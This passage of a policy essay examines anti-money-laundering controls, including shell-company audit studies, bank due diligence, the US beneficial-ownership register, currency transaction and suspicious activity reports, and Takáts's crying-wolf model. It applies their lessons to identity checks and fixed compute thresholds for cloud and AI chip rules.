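They repeated the exercise in 2020–21, after a decade of new laws on company ownership. The share of emails that brought an offer with no documents rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that brought a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, treat the comparison as tentative because the second list of firms came from a more thorough search, but it is hard to see an improvement in these figures. The 2022 paper also compares the first round's results with a score for how strict each country's laws were in 2010.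 Stricter laws were associated with better behaviour, but they accounted for only about a sixth of the variation between countries, with the United States as the most important outlier.

### Asking the banks

Agents who form companies face little supervision in many countries and almost none in the United States. Banks are closely supervised, so one would expect them to check customers better. The same three researchers tested this by setting up a dozen real companies and asking for corporate accounts. The project covered 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediary firms that help companies get accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021).

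*Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), an earlier version of the bank study, takes its list of banks from SWIFT, the network that carries messages about international transfers. The researchers sent each bank three emails at least three months apart, 15,563 in all. The low-risk companies were from Australia or New Zealand. Others were from the British Virgin Islands or the Seychelles, from Papua New Guinea or Bangladesh to signal corruption, or from Pakistan to signal terrorist financing. Some emails said that the owner would not disclose his identity. The researchers also varied the company's turnover between $500,000 and $30 million to see whether banks would take more risk for a richer client.

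Banks answered 22.7% of the emails, about the same rate as for a harmless enquiry sent beforehand. Turnover made no significant difference. The Pakistani company and the secretive owner received more refusals and fewer replies, but the banks still willing to deal with them did not check them more closely. FATF expects both refusals and closer checks for risky customers. About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that these had to be the owner's, so a passport copy from the company's representative might have been enough.

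Before the experiment, Findley and colleagues asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and the scholars expected banks to be highly sensitive to risk. The published version describes their error more mildly than the draft did. Its abstract, posted with the data, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk" but describes the effects as small. In a summary of *Banking bad?* for the journal, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest that banks follow routines. A clerk with a checklist can ask every applicant for a passport, but the checklist gives little help in judging whether a consultancy from Papua New Guinea is more unusual than the previous applicant.

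An unsolicited email is an unusual way to open a corporate account, and a careful launderer would probably use an introducer. But evidence from inside banks also suggests that customer checks are weak. In 2011 the British regulator found that over half of the banks it surveyed had skipped the extra checks on high-risk customers, sometimes because the customer was "from a respectable family". David Lewis, then FATF's executive secretary, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had become "a tick-box process".

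### The American ownership register

In January 2021, Congress tried a more direct approach by passing the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN themselves. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. Investigators could search the database, and banks could consult it with a customer's consent, but the public could not. Reporting began in January 2024, and FinCEN expected about 32 million existing companies to file. Business groups sued, federal judges blocked the requirement, higher courts reinstated it, and the filing deadlines changed repeatedly.

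In March 2025 the Treasury dropped most of the reporting requirement, which Bessent presented as relief for small businesses from a burdensome regulation. The Act let him exempt a class of companies only if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be highly useful to national security or law enforcement, so the decision was also a judgment about how useful the data were. FinCEN then issued an interim rule exempting domestic companies. On 11 August 2026 it announced a final rule making the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need to name only owners who are not US persons.

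A foreigner who forms a company in Cyprus and registers it in Delaware must therefore tell FinCEN who she is, but one who forms the company in Delaware need not. The shell-company experiments suggest that this is backwards, because American agents were among the least likely in the world to ask for a passport. Without a report to FinCEN, the agent's file would now often be the only record of who bought the company.

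The loss may still be smaller than it looks. When Findley and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, Britain's public ownership register did not verify entries, and they found among them a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Honest owners fill in such a form and dishonest ones lie, although the lie gives prosecutors something to charge. In November 2025 Britain began to require identity checks on directors and owners, which should stop invented names, though not nominees. The experiments cannot settle whether registers help, since they measured whether agents asked for documents. The American register never ran at full scale, so nobody can say what it would have caught. (In Europe the argument has been more about privacy, and in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down unrestricted public access to the registers.)

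Identifying the beneficial owners of American companies now depends mostly on the bank's own duty to do so, and that duty may change as well. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in September that FinCEN was preparing a new rule on it.

### Foreign customers in the cloud

Banks check all their customers, but the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have had American cloud providers verify only foreign ones, following Trump's 2021 order. NSTAC, a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, had reviewed the checks in that order in September 2023. It concluded that they "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure and might cause friction with allies whose help matters against cyberattacks. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosts, data centres and cloud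 firms, quoted this finding when it asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal.

NSTAC's members are mostly industry executives and the coalition's members would have had to do the checking, so neither is neutral. But the finding is plausible, because an attacker may need only a small server for a few days and can rent one with a stolen card and a stolen identity. When the provider closes the account, the attacker opens another. The coalition also complained that, three years after the order, Commerce had no reliable data on which services attackers used or how identity checks would reduce the harm.

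The coalition's main argument is that a rule requiring checks on foreign customers would lead providers to check everyone. A provider that must verify its foreign customers first has to work out which customers are foreign, and a foreign customer can easily give a false American address. The provider could be confident that someone is not foreign only by verifying everyone, Americans included, and the threat of fines and criminal penalties would push it to do so. The coalition also said that Commerce's definition of the services covered was loose enough to include blog hosting and perhaps virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's traffic. It argued that people would in effect have to "get a license to use the Internet".

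This argument seems right against a rule with no size threshold, but it does not show that identity checks are pointless for large AI clusters, because NSTAC was concerned with accounts that attackers can open cheaply and abandon. The November 2026 rule starts at an amount of computing power equivalent to 95 servers with eight H100 chips each, according to National Law Review. Customers rent that much by negotiating a contract, not with a stolen card, and a provider has few customers of that size to look into.

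The rule also depends on information that an identity check can provide. BIS restricts companies according to where they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters, whatever they plan to do with the chips. Customer checks at banks disappoint partly because a name doesn't reveal intent. For the same reason, a verified name helps much less with Egan and Heim's other aim, noticing a customer who might be building something dangerous.

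The contrast with cheap accounts is weaker than this suggests, because the threshold appears to apply to everything a data centre provides to restricted companies taken together. A hundred small Chinese-owned customers could then add up to a breach, and an operator with thousands of clients would have to ask all of them who owns them, which is the coalition's problem on a smaller scale. Faster chips will make this worse. By National Law Review's estimate, 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s, just over three racks' worth, are enough to pass the threshold, so unless BIS raises it, it will gradually cover quite ordinary contracts.

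A large customer is easy to identify by name, but the rule depends on who owns it, and banks did badly at checking ownership. Egan and Heim expected compute customers to have their ownership details ready because their banks would already have asked for them. The bank experiment makes that doubtful. A company in Shenzhen that wants a few hundred chips can easily afford a Singapore subsidiary with a local director, and an operator that asks only for "a passport copy" will receive the director's, not the owner's.

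## Reports triggered by a fixed threshold

An identity check leaves a name on file at the bank, and often nobody outside the bank ever asks for it, whereas a CTR sends the name to the government. The CTR is the simplest report in the regime because it depends only on the amount of cash and requires no judgment from the bank. Staff establish who brought the cash and whose it is, then send FinCEN an electronic form with 57 fields, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Examiners can easily check whether a bank has complied, and customers cannot talk a clerk out of filing. But which transactions get reported depends on a single dollar threshold, which the Treasury set in 1972.

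### Who opens the reports

Banks and other firms filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found from FinCEN's access records that law enforcement agencies had opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's portal. By the end of the period, agencies had opened only 7.6% of the reports filed in 2014, which had been available the longest.

These figures leave out agencies such as the FBI that copy the reports into their own systems. GAO could include those agencies only for fiscal year 2023, when agencies opened about 4 million of the decade's reports, less than 3% of the total. The share that someone has opened at some point must be higher, but even if agencies had opened 4 million different reports in each of the ten years, about three-quarters would have gone unopened.

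Whether a report was opened is also a poor measure of whether it was used. The IRS investigators' system logs a CTR whenever an agent loads a page that includes it, and users of FinCEN's portal can download 5,000 reports at a time. But an agent who finds what she needs on the search results screen leaves no record.

Investigators defend the low numbers by saying that they use CTRs as a directory, which is more useful when it is complete, even if most entries are never looked up. For instance, a CTR may name the employee who brought a company's cash to the bank when the bank's own records do not. GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access, and 60% replied. From the answers, it estimated that 96% of agencies used CTRs, 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions, and 47% searched them as standard practice in every case.

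The same survey suggests that agencies could manage with fewer of them. An estimated 90% could have used SARs instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. CTRs also start few cases. IRS investigators, who keep better records of this than most agencies, traced about 35 new cases a year to CTRs between 2020 and 2022, or roughly one for every half-million reports that firms filed. (Other agencies may have started more, but few of them keep count.)

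The amount in a report is only weakly related to whether the report is useful, so raising the threshold would be a poor way to remove useless ones. In fiscal year 2023 agencies opened 3.4% of the CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. The type of firm that filed made a bigger difference. Agencies opened 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses and 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions.

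An alternative is to exempt more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants, which officials at the IRS, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO they would support. The gain would probably be modest. Food shops, restaurants and petrol stations accounted for at least 15% of the decade's CTRs, but also for about 10% of those that agencies opened in 2023. Banks can already exempt some business customers, but large banks said they rarely do so because filing a report is cheaper and less risky than documenting an exemption.

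### How $10,000 became a smaller number

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold. The US consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 304.7 in 2023, so $10,000 in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,900 in 2023. GAO calculates $72,880 from the same index. If prices have risen by 3% a year since 2023, the figure is now close to $80,000.

By 2023, the $10,000 threshold was worth only about $1,370 in 1972 money. The $12,400 that the restaurant owner deposited after her busy weekend would have been about $1,700 in 1972, far too little to trigger a report. As prices rise, more of the ordinary payments for the same meals, wages and deliveries exceed the fixed threshold. Had the Treasury raised the threshold with prices, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every year since 2014.

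Factors other than inflation also affected the number of reports, which rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. Software has become better than tellers at noticing several small deposits that add up to a large one, which adds reports, while card payments have presumably reduced the number by keeping some cash out of the banks.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025, a House bill from Representative Barry Loudermilk and the Senate's STREAMLINE Act, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000. The Senate bill would also require regular adjustments for inflation. The American Bankers Association asks for at least $30,000. Because $30,000 is worth about $4,100 in 1972 money, the bills would only partly make up for inflation since then. Doubling the threshold would cut filings by about 65%, and adjusting it fully for inflation would cut them by at least 90%, so the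 reduction at $30,000 would fall somewhere between.

GAO estimates that 76% of agencies think a higher threshold would harm their ability to fight crime, and that 52% think they would benefit from a lower one. GAO nevertheless recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs, by raising the threshold or widening the exemptions, and FinCEN agreed. IRS investigators objected that this would seriously damage their work. Their concern is reasonable, since half of the CTRs in their cases are for less than about $12,500. The evidence still seems to favour a higher threshold, because agencies can get much of the information they would lose from SARs and bank records.

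The Treasury set the threshold by regulation, so it could change the amount without Congress. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report within a year, but it had not done so by July 2024.

### Splitting the cash

A fixed threshold also lets people avoid a report by keeping each transaction below it. This mattered little until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers with foreign banks, and other banks began to take filing seriously. Customers then had a reason to keep each deposit under $10,000. It was unclear whether this was illegal, because the duty to report fell on the bank, and some courts held that it was not.

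In 1986 Congress outlawed structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting threshold. In 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up a day's cash transactions when they knew the transactions were by or for the same person.

Structuring is a crime even when the money comes from a legal source. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 in gambling debts, and the casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000. It then provided a car and an employee to take him to local banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. Prosecutors now need to prove only that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant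 to avoid it.

Homeland Security investigators told GAO that one reason to keep the current threshold is that it would be harder to prove a suspect knew a new one. This difficulty is real but should fade as people learn the new number.

A more persuasive argument for CTRs is that criminals know about the threshold and change their behaviour to stay under it, which many officials told GAO makes them easier to catch. This benefit does not depend on anyone opening the CTRs. A drug dealer who makes six deposits of $9,000 draws more attention than he would with one deposit of $54,000. Firms reported more than 900,000 instances of this practice, known as structuring, on SARs in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, and agencies opened SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times a year through FinCEN's portal. Investigators therefore seem to use these reports far more readily than CTRs, although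 the two sets of figures count different things. The argument supports having a well-known threshold, but it gives little reason to keep that threshold at $10,000.

Those SARs also cover people who only want to keep their finances private. Bank staff told GAO that some customers, when they learn about the form, cancel the transaction or break it into smaller ones. If the restaurant owner split a deposit to keep the government from knowing her takings, she would probably commit a federal crime, and the bank would have to file a SAR on her instead of the routine report.

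The 1987 rule also leads some banks to collect information on deposits below the threshold. They record the identity of everyone who brings in cash, or of anyone who brings in more than $500, in case one business's deposits for the day total more than $10,000. Most of this information never goes into a report.

### Lowering a threshold on purpose

FinCEN can lower the CTR threshold in one area for a limited time by issuing a geographic targeting order. In 2025 it did so for money services businesses near the Mexican border to find drug cartels' cash. At first these firms had to report cash transactions above $200. In September 2025 FinCEN raised the minimum to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*, and the order has since covered transactions between that amount and the usual $10,000 threshold. A worker who cashes two weeks' wages can easily pass $1,000. Staff must check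 the customer's identity, and PolicyRisk notes that they cannot write "known customer" on the report, even for a regular customer.

Starting with these firms makes some sense, since agencies open a much larger share of their CTRs than of the banks'. But those CTRs were for more than $10,000, and GAO's figures are no reason to expect investigators to find a report on $1,500 as useful.

FinCEN reissued the order on 2 September 2026, to run until 1 March 2027, and made it much narrower. According to Morrison Foerster, it dropped the counties in California and Arizona, and in Texas and New Mexico it replaced whole counties with particular zip codes. Some of the businesses had challenged the order in court. FinCEN has revised the border threshold or its coverage at every renewal, while the national threshold has stayed the same for 54 years. One reason is that a targeting order lapses after about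 six months unless officials renew it, whereas a regulation stays in force until someone amends it.

FinCEN has also given up a plan to lower a different threshold nationwide. Financial institutions must keep records of transfers of $3,000 or more and, under the Travel Rule, pass identifying information to the next institution that handles the money. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed cutting the threshold for both requirements to $250 for transfers that begin or end outside the United States. FinCEN argued that criminals were moving money in smaller amounts. Crypto groups such as Coin Center objected that ordinary payments would come under "warrantless financial surveillance", according to The Block's *US Treasury walks back crypto surveillance 'travel rule' proposal* (2026).

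The agencies withdrew the plan in November 2026, saying that more than five years had passed and that cryptocurrency markets had changed. We can therefore infer little from the withdrawal about whether they still think $250 would be too low. They had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. Some commenters wanted the threshold raised because it dates from 1995 and prices have risen since, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1995, so the unchanged threshold is now worth about half as much in real terms.

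### A fixed threshold for compute

The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips also turns on a fixed number, 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s. (One H100 counts as 15,832 TPP, its speed in trillions of 16-bit operations a second multiplied by 16.)

Those chips never keep up their peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At 40% of peak, a reasonable figure for a large training run, they do 3 × 10¹⁷ a second, or about 9.5 × 10²⁴ in a year. A customer with this much capacity would need:

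- just over one year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which EU regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk;
- about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶, the level in Biden's 2023 order.

The conversion is approximate, because TPP depends on the bit length of each operation and the other two thresholds count only operations. If the customer trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips would do twice as many operations and reach 10²⁵ in about six months.

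Nobody would spend ten years on a training run, so the threshold would be a poor choice for a rule meant to spot dangerous models. It makes more sense for BIS's stated aim of closing a gap in the chip controls, since many medium-sized contracts can together give China a lot of computing power.

The number will drift, however, and faster than the CTR's did. National Law Review estimates how many of each chip it takes to pass the threshold:

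| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The B300 came out about three years after the H100 and has 3.4 times its TPP. Consumer prices took about twenty years after 1972 to rise by as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the drift, because a B300 also costs more than an H100, but the cost of a given amount of TPP has been falling. With a fixed threshold, this would affect data-centre operators much as inflation affected banks. They would have to ask about more customers, and a smaller share of those customers would be worth asking about.

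Better algorithms cause the opposite problem. If improved training methods halve the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over three years. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ would then miss a model as capable as the ones it was written for. With a fixed threshold, officials could end up asking about more harmless customers while missing more of the capable models.

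The CTR does not have this second problem, because $10,000 in cash does not become more dangerous over time, and the Treasury could correct most of the drift by tying the threshold to the price index. No such index exists for the compute needed to build a dangerous model, so someone would have to review the evidence and choose a new number every year or two. The CTR's history suggests that an agency with the power to do this may well not use it, even after Congress sets a deadline. BIS could instead give its threshold an expiry date, as FinCEN must with the border order, so that officials would have to justify the number again to keep it.

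Customers can also split their use of compute to stay below a threshold. The rule counts linked sites together, but it misses customers who rent from several unconnected operators, because each operator sees only its own share, just as each of Ratzlaf's banks saw only its own cheque. Splitting makes a large training run much less efficient, but a company that mainly runs finished models can spread the work over many separate servers with very little loss. The rule's threshold of 758 chips is low enough to cover many such companies.

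## Reports triggered by suspicion

Anyone who knows a fixed threshold can stay under it. In 1996 American regulators therefore added the suspicious activity report (SAR), which has a minimum amount but otherwise depends on what the bank finds suspicious. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, argues that they left suspicion vague on purpose, so that launderers would have no simple rule to work around and banks would have to keep learning how laundering is done. The drawback is that bank staff have to judge what is suspicious, and an examiner may later disagree.

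### From alert to filing

The bank's software would probably flag the machinery exporter's $60,000 because nearly all of it left the day after it arrived. An analyst closes the alert if there is an ordinary explanation. If there isn't, the bank looks through the account's history and decides whether to file a SAR. If it files, someone writes a description of what happened and why it looks odd. The last of the five steps in the FFIEC manual, as GAO describes them, is to keep monitoring the account. If the transfers continue, the bank may file again, so one customer can be the subject of several SARs.

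The best-known count of how many alerts get this far is the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Nineteen of the institute's member banks, with assets from about $50 billion to over $500 billion, supplied figures for 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. (The ratio is approximate, since several alerts can end in one SAR and some SARs start with a branch employee rather than the software.)

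Some of the banks also recorded whether law enforcement followed up with an inquiry. At those banks, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry, which would mean that about one alert in 600 led to contact from an investigator. The banks classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. A median of roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a SAR, and investigators followed up on 0.3%.

The Bank Policy Institute ran this study itself, and its members would save money if the reporting duties shrank. *Exemptions to Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2021), its letter to regulators, describes it as an advocacy group for the nation's leading banks. But the definition of follow-up probably matters more than the sponsor. An agent who reads a SAR, notes an account number and subpoenas a different bank has used the report, but the bank that filed it never finds out. The 4% is therefore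 better read as a minimum.

Europol, the EU's police agency, has no such reason to play down the value of reports, and its figure is also low. According to *Europol urges action after record number of money laundering tip-offs*, a Reuters story in Hürriyet Daily News, European banks flagged almost a million transactions in 2014 and the authorities investigated one in ten. Europol's proposed remedy was better data from banks. An investigation is a more serious step than an inquiry to a bank, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing, but on either measure at least nine in ten reports had no visible result.

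No newer study repeats the bank survey, but FinCEN's figures for fiscal year 2025 allow a rough check. SARs on subjects of five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational gangs, add up to about 20,000, or 0.4% of all SARs filed that year. The share for all agencies must be higher, since this counts only the FBI. Yet the FBI linked 38.8% of its active investigations of complex financial crime to a SAR or CTR, and 47.6% of those in its organised-crime drug programme.

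### Why most alarms are false

A low follow-up rate does not by itself show that banks do their job badly. Any search for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Three numbers determine how many:

- r, the share of customers who really are of concern;
- d, the detection rate, or the share of those customers whom the check flags;
- f, the false-alarm rate, or the share of harmless customers whom it flags by mistake.

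The share of flagged customers who are of concern is then

**(r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)**

The top line counts the correct flags and the bottom line counts all flags.

Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom launder money. Its software is impressively accurate, catching 90% of launderers and wrongly flagging only 1% of everyone else. It flags nine launderers and about 10,000 harmless customers, so about 0.09% of the flags, or one in 1,100, are correct. If analysts then dismiss 96% of the flags, as the ratio in the bank survey suggests, and never dismiss a correct one, they file about 400 reports, of which nine, or just over 2%, concern a launderer.

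Suppose a hypothetical compute provider has 200 large customers, two of whom are of concern. Its check also catches 90% of customers of concern, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, five times the bank's rate. On average it flags 1.8 customers of concern and 9.9 others, so about 15% of its flags are correct. That is a higher share than the bank's, despite the less accurate check, because customers of concern are a thousand times more common among the provider's customers. To reach the same share, the bank would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless customers to about 1 in 20,000.

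The share of the provider's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common customers of concern are. The figure of two in 200 is an assumption, and nobody knows the true figure for compute. If only one large customer in 10,000 were of concern, the share would fall to about 0.2%. The provider would still flag only about ten customers, because it has few large customers, and an official could look into all of them in a few weeks.

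Some bank searches look for things much rarer than one in 100,000. The institute's members also check payments and customers against sanctions lists, and they reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The formula treats the false-alarm rate as fixed, but a bank can choose how much suspicion it needs before it files a report. Takáts modelled that choice in a paper, a revised version of which was published in *The Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* in 2011. He compares banks to the boy who cried wolf, whose neighbours stopped listening because he raised the alarm too often.

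In the model, a bank handles a transfer that may be laundering. If the bank spends money on monitoring the transfer, it gets a high or low signal, which is right more often than not but never certain. It can file a report, at a cost, or stay silent. Officials see only whether the bank filed, because a short report cannot include everything the bank knows, and they put more effort into transfers that are more likely to be laundering. If they uncover laundering that the bank did not report, they fine the bank. The bank loses only the time spent on filing if it makes a false report.

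The bank therefore compares the cost of filing with the fine it can expect if it does not file. That expected fine is the chance that the transfer is laundering, times the chance that officials find out, times the size of the fine. It is always larger for a transfer with a high signal, so a moderate fine makes the bank report only those transfers. If the fine is large enough, the expected fine on an ordinary-looking transfer also exceeds the cost of filing, and the bank reports that one too.

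Here is an example with invented numbers. One transfer in 100 is laundering, and the signal is right 90% of the time. A transfer with a high signal therefore has a 1-in-12 chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has about a 1-in-900 chance. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank $20, and a report costs $100. Suppose officials uncover half of the laundering in transfers with a 1-in-12 chance, and that the share they uncover in other transfers falls in proportion to the chance, as it does in the model.

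| Fine for missed laundering | What the bank does | Chance that a report concerns laundering | Share of all laundering uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Skips monitoring and risks the fine | No reports | 6% |
| $1 million | Reports only transfers with a high signal | 1 in 12 | 45% |
| $20 million | Reports every transfer | 1 in 100 | 6% |

With the $1 million fine, the expected penalty for not reporting an ordinary-looking transfer is about $8, far less than the $100 a report costs. With the $20 million fine, the expected penalty is about $150, so the bank files. Officials then receive a report on every transfer, which gives them no more information than receiving no reports. Society is worse off than with the small fine because the bank also pays to monitor and file. Fines between about $500,000 and $13 million would lead the bank to report selectively.

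Takáts calls the rise and fall of prosecutions an information Laffer curve, after the idea that tax revenue falls if rates go too high. He draws several conclusions that most legislators would find counterintuitive.

Takáts suggests lowering the fines. Banks are informants rather than criminals, so the largest possible fine does not deter a crime and only distorts what banks tell officials. Takáts also suggests a safe harbour, a period in which a bank with a good reporting record would face no fines.

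Each unnecessary report makes the others less informative, but the bank that files it does not bear the consequences. A fee for each report would give banks a reason to file fewer unnecessary ones. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so that banks would pay on balance only for filing too many.

**Fines should be smaller for more harmful crimes.** Officials investigate these crimes harder, so the bank is more likely to be caught even if the fine stays the same. In the example, if the harm rose by half, the highest fine that still produces selective reports would fall from $13 million to about $9 million. Takáts thinks raising fines after the PATRIOT Act was intuitive but mistaken.

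Cheaper reporting also makes the problem worse, because the cost of filing is what stops a bank from reporting everything. If software cut the cost of a report in the example from $100 to $25, the highest safe fine would fall to about $3 million. In practice, filing is still expensive. A Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours per SAR, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Banks still file more SARs every year, so they must think not filing is riskier.

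### Does the model fit?

Takáts reports that FinCEN's penalties for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs from US banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN worried that firms were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious", a practice called defensive filing, in which firms report doubtful cases mainly to avoid a penalty for missing one. One false report of money laundering named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader.

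These figures fit the model, but they cover only a few years of national totals, with nothing to compare them with. Prosecutions could have fallen because agents moved to terrorism cases after 2001, or because prosecutors preferred other charges. Takáts also has to assume that the volume of laundering stayed level, and he admits that nobody can measure it precisely. He describes the evidence as scattered and offers his remedies as suggestions for debate.

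*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses records from the Bank of Italy and the UIF, Italy's financial intelligence unit. It compares changes in reporting at banks that were inspected with changes at banks that were not (a difference-in-differences design). Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities took some action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The Bank of Italy and the UIF both have an interest in finding that oversight works, but the design is much stronger than a comparison of national totals.

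The Italian result is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point. It suggests that Italian banks had not reached that point, though American banks may well have. In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties on three firms, one of them TD Bank. Penalties that large are rare, but smaller findings are common. GAO reports that examiners cited BSA violations at about 23% of the banks they supervised each year from 2015 to 2018.

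Examiners may also push up the number of reports without fining banks. Testifying for large banks before the Senate Banking Committee in 2018, Greg Baer complained that examiners grade banks on policies, procedures and counts of things such as alerts and SARs, and do not know when a report has helped to catch someone (*Testimony of Greg Baer*). He was arguing for lighter rules, but his complaint fits GAO's findings on feedback, described below.

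The weakest assumption in the model is that officials use reports mainly to choose whom to investigate. An agent who already has a suspect searches for that person's name, and useless reports on other people do not slow the search. Even a very doubtful SAR on the suspect may supply an address or an account number. Few IRS criminal cases begin with a bank report, and in nine out of ten of those cases the report is a SAR. Dilution therefore seems to affect a small part of investigators' work. But so few cases may begin with a SAR because there are too many SARs to sort through, and the published figures are not enough to show which explanation is right.

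### What investigators say

GAO's 2020 survey, done at Congress's request, is the most careful evidence that bank reports are useful. GAO drew its sample at random from about 42,300 staff, and 57% answered. More than 72% of investigators said they had used the reports, 59% to start an investigation and 44% to work on a prosecution. GAO thinks the figure for prosecutions may be too low, since SARs are confidential and a prosecutor may receive bank records without learning that a SAR led to them.

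People who like the reports may have been more willing to answer the survey. But even if nobody who ignored it had ever used a report, about 40% of investigators would have used one. At the IRS, 91% of staff who started investigations used the reports to do so, compared with 51% to 67% at the other five agencies.

The question was also fairly easy to say yes to, since one use in four years would count. A more demanding question was how often staff who used the reports to start investigations had found one that gave them a basis, or part of one, for opening a case. About 20% answered almost always, 26% frequently, 35% occasionally, and 15% not often or never.

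By its own figures, the IRS searched the bank reports in 94% of its criminal cases in fiscal year 2025, and nearly 80% of the main subjects had a SAR filed on them. In the three years to 2025, 99% of its refund fraud cases involved a subject with some kind of bank report on file. Teams of agents in all 94 federal judicial districts meet regularly to read SARs and hand out leads, and the IRS credits them with seizing $385.4 million over the same three years. FinCEN says that the FBI arrested 5,957 people "tied to" bank reports in 2025, and that 2,795 were convicted.

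The 80% is much higher than the share for random adults would be, since firms file 4.8 million SARs a year in a country with well over 250 million adults. Some of the overlap may arise because a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer often reviews the account and then files a SAR, but this seems unlikely to explain most of it.

In the formula's terms, the IRS's 80% is close to a detection rate for suspects the IRS already knows about, while the 4% that critics quote from the bank survey is closer to the share of flags that are useful. A system that flags a great many people, like the invented bank with a million customers, can have a high detection rate even though very few of its flags are useful. Each side in the dispute has usually quoted the number that supports its case.

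Other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The IRS reports a 98% conviction rate in cases where the subject had a bank report, but it gives no rate for cases without one. An arrest "tied to" a report means only that a report exists on the person arrested. In FinCEN's 2025 survey of its users, about 91% of some 1,400 respondents called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns in a footnote that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. GAO found in 2024 that the surveys for 2018 to 2022 had even lower response rates, from 2% to 10%.

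FinCEN's annual awards for investigators give a better sense of how agents use the reports. In 2025 agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions, which produced 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures. Investigators reviewed 16,172 bank reports in these cases, or more than 400 per case. If that is typical of large cases, it supports the argument that reports are useful in bulk, as pieces of a network, even when no single one would justify an inquiry to the bank. But these are the best cases, so they aren't evidence of how useful the ordinary SAR is.

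### Nobody keeps the score

These disputes persist largely because agencies rarely record whether a report helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) describes feedback to banks as irregular and limited to relatively few institutions. FinCEN then studied the value of the reports, asking the agencies for comprehensive data, and concluded in 2020 that they collected such data inconsistently or not at all.

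Congress then required the Justice Department, under a law that took effect in 2021, to provide yearly statistics on how agencies use the reports, including how often they contribute to arrests and convictions. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that none of the agencies the department contacted had provided the statistics the law describes. Two agencies that did track some uses were missing from the first annual report because the department had no procedure for following up on its requests. The second report contained more statistics.

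In 2024 GAO also recommended collecting government-wide data on the outcomes of money-laundering investigations. The Justice Department chose to do this using the case database of the Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a joint programme of several agencies. The department then closed the programme in July 2025 and moved some of its functions elsewhere. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in its latest update.

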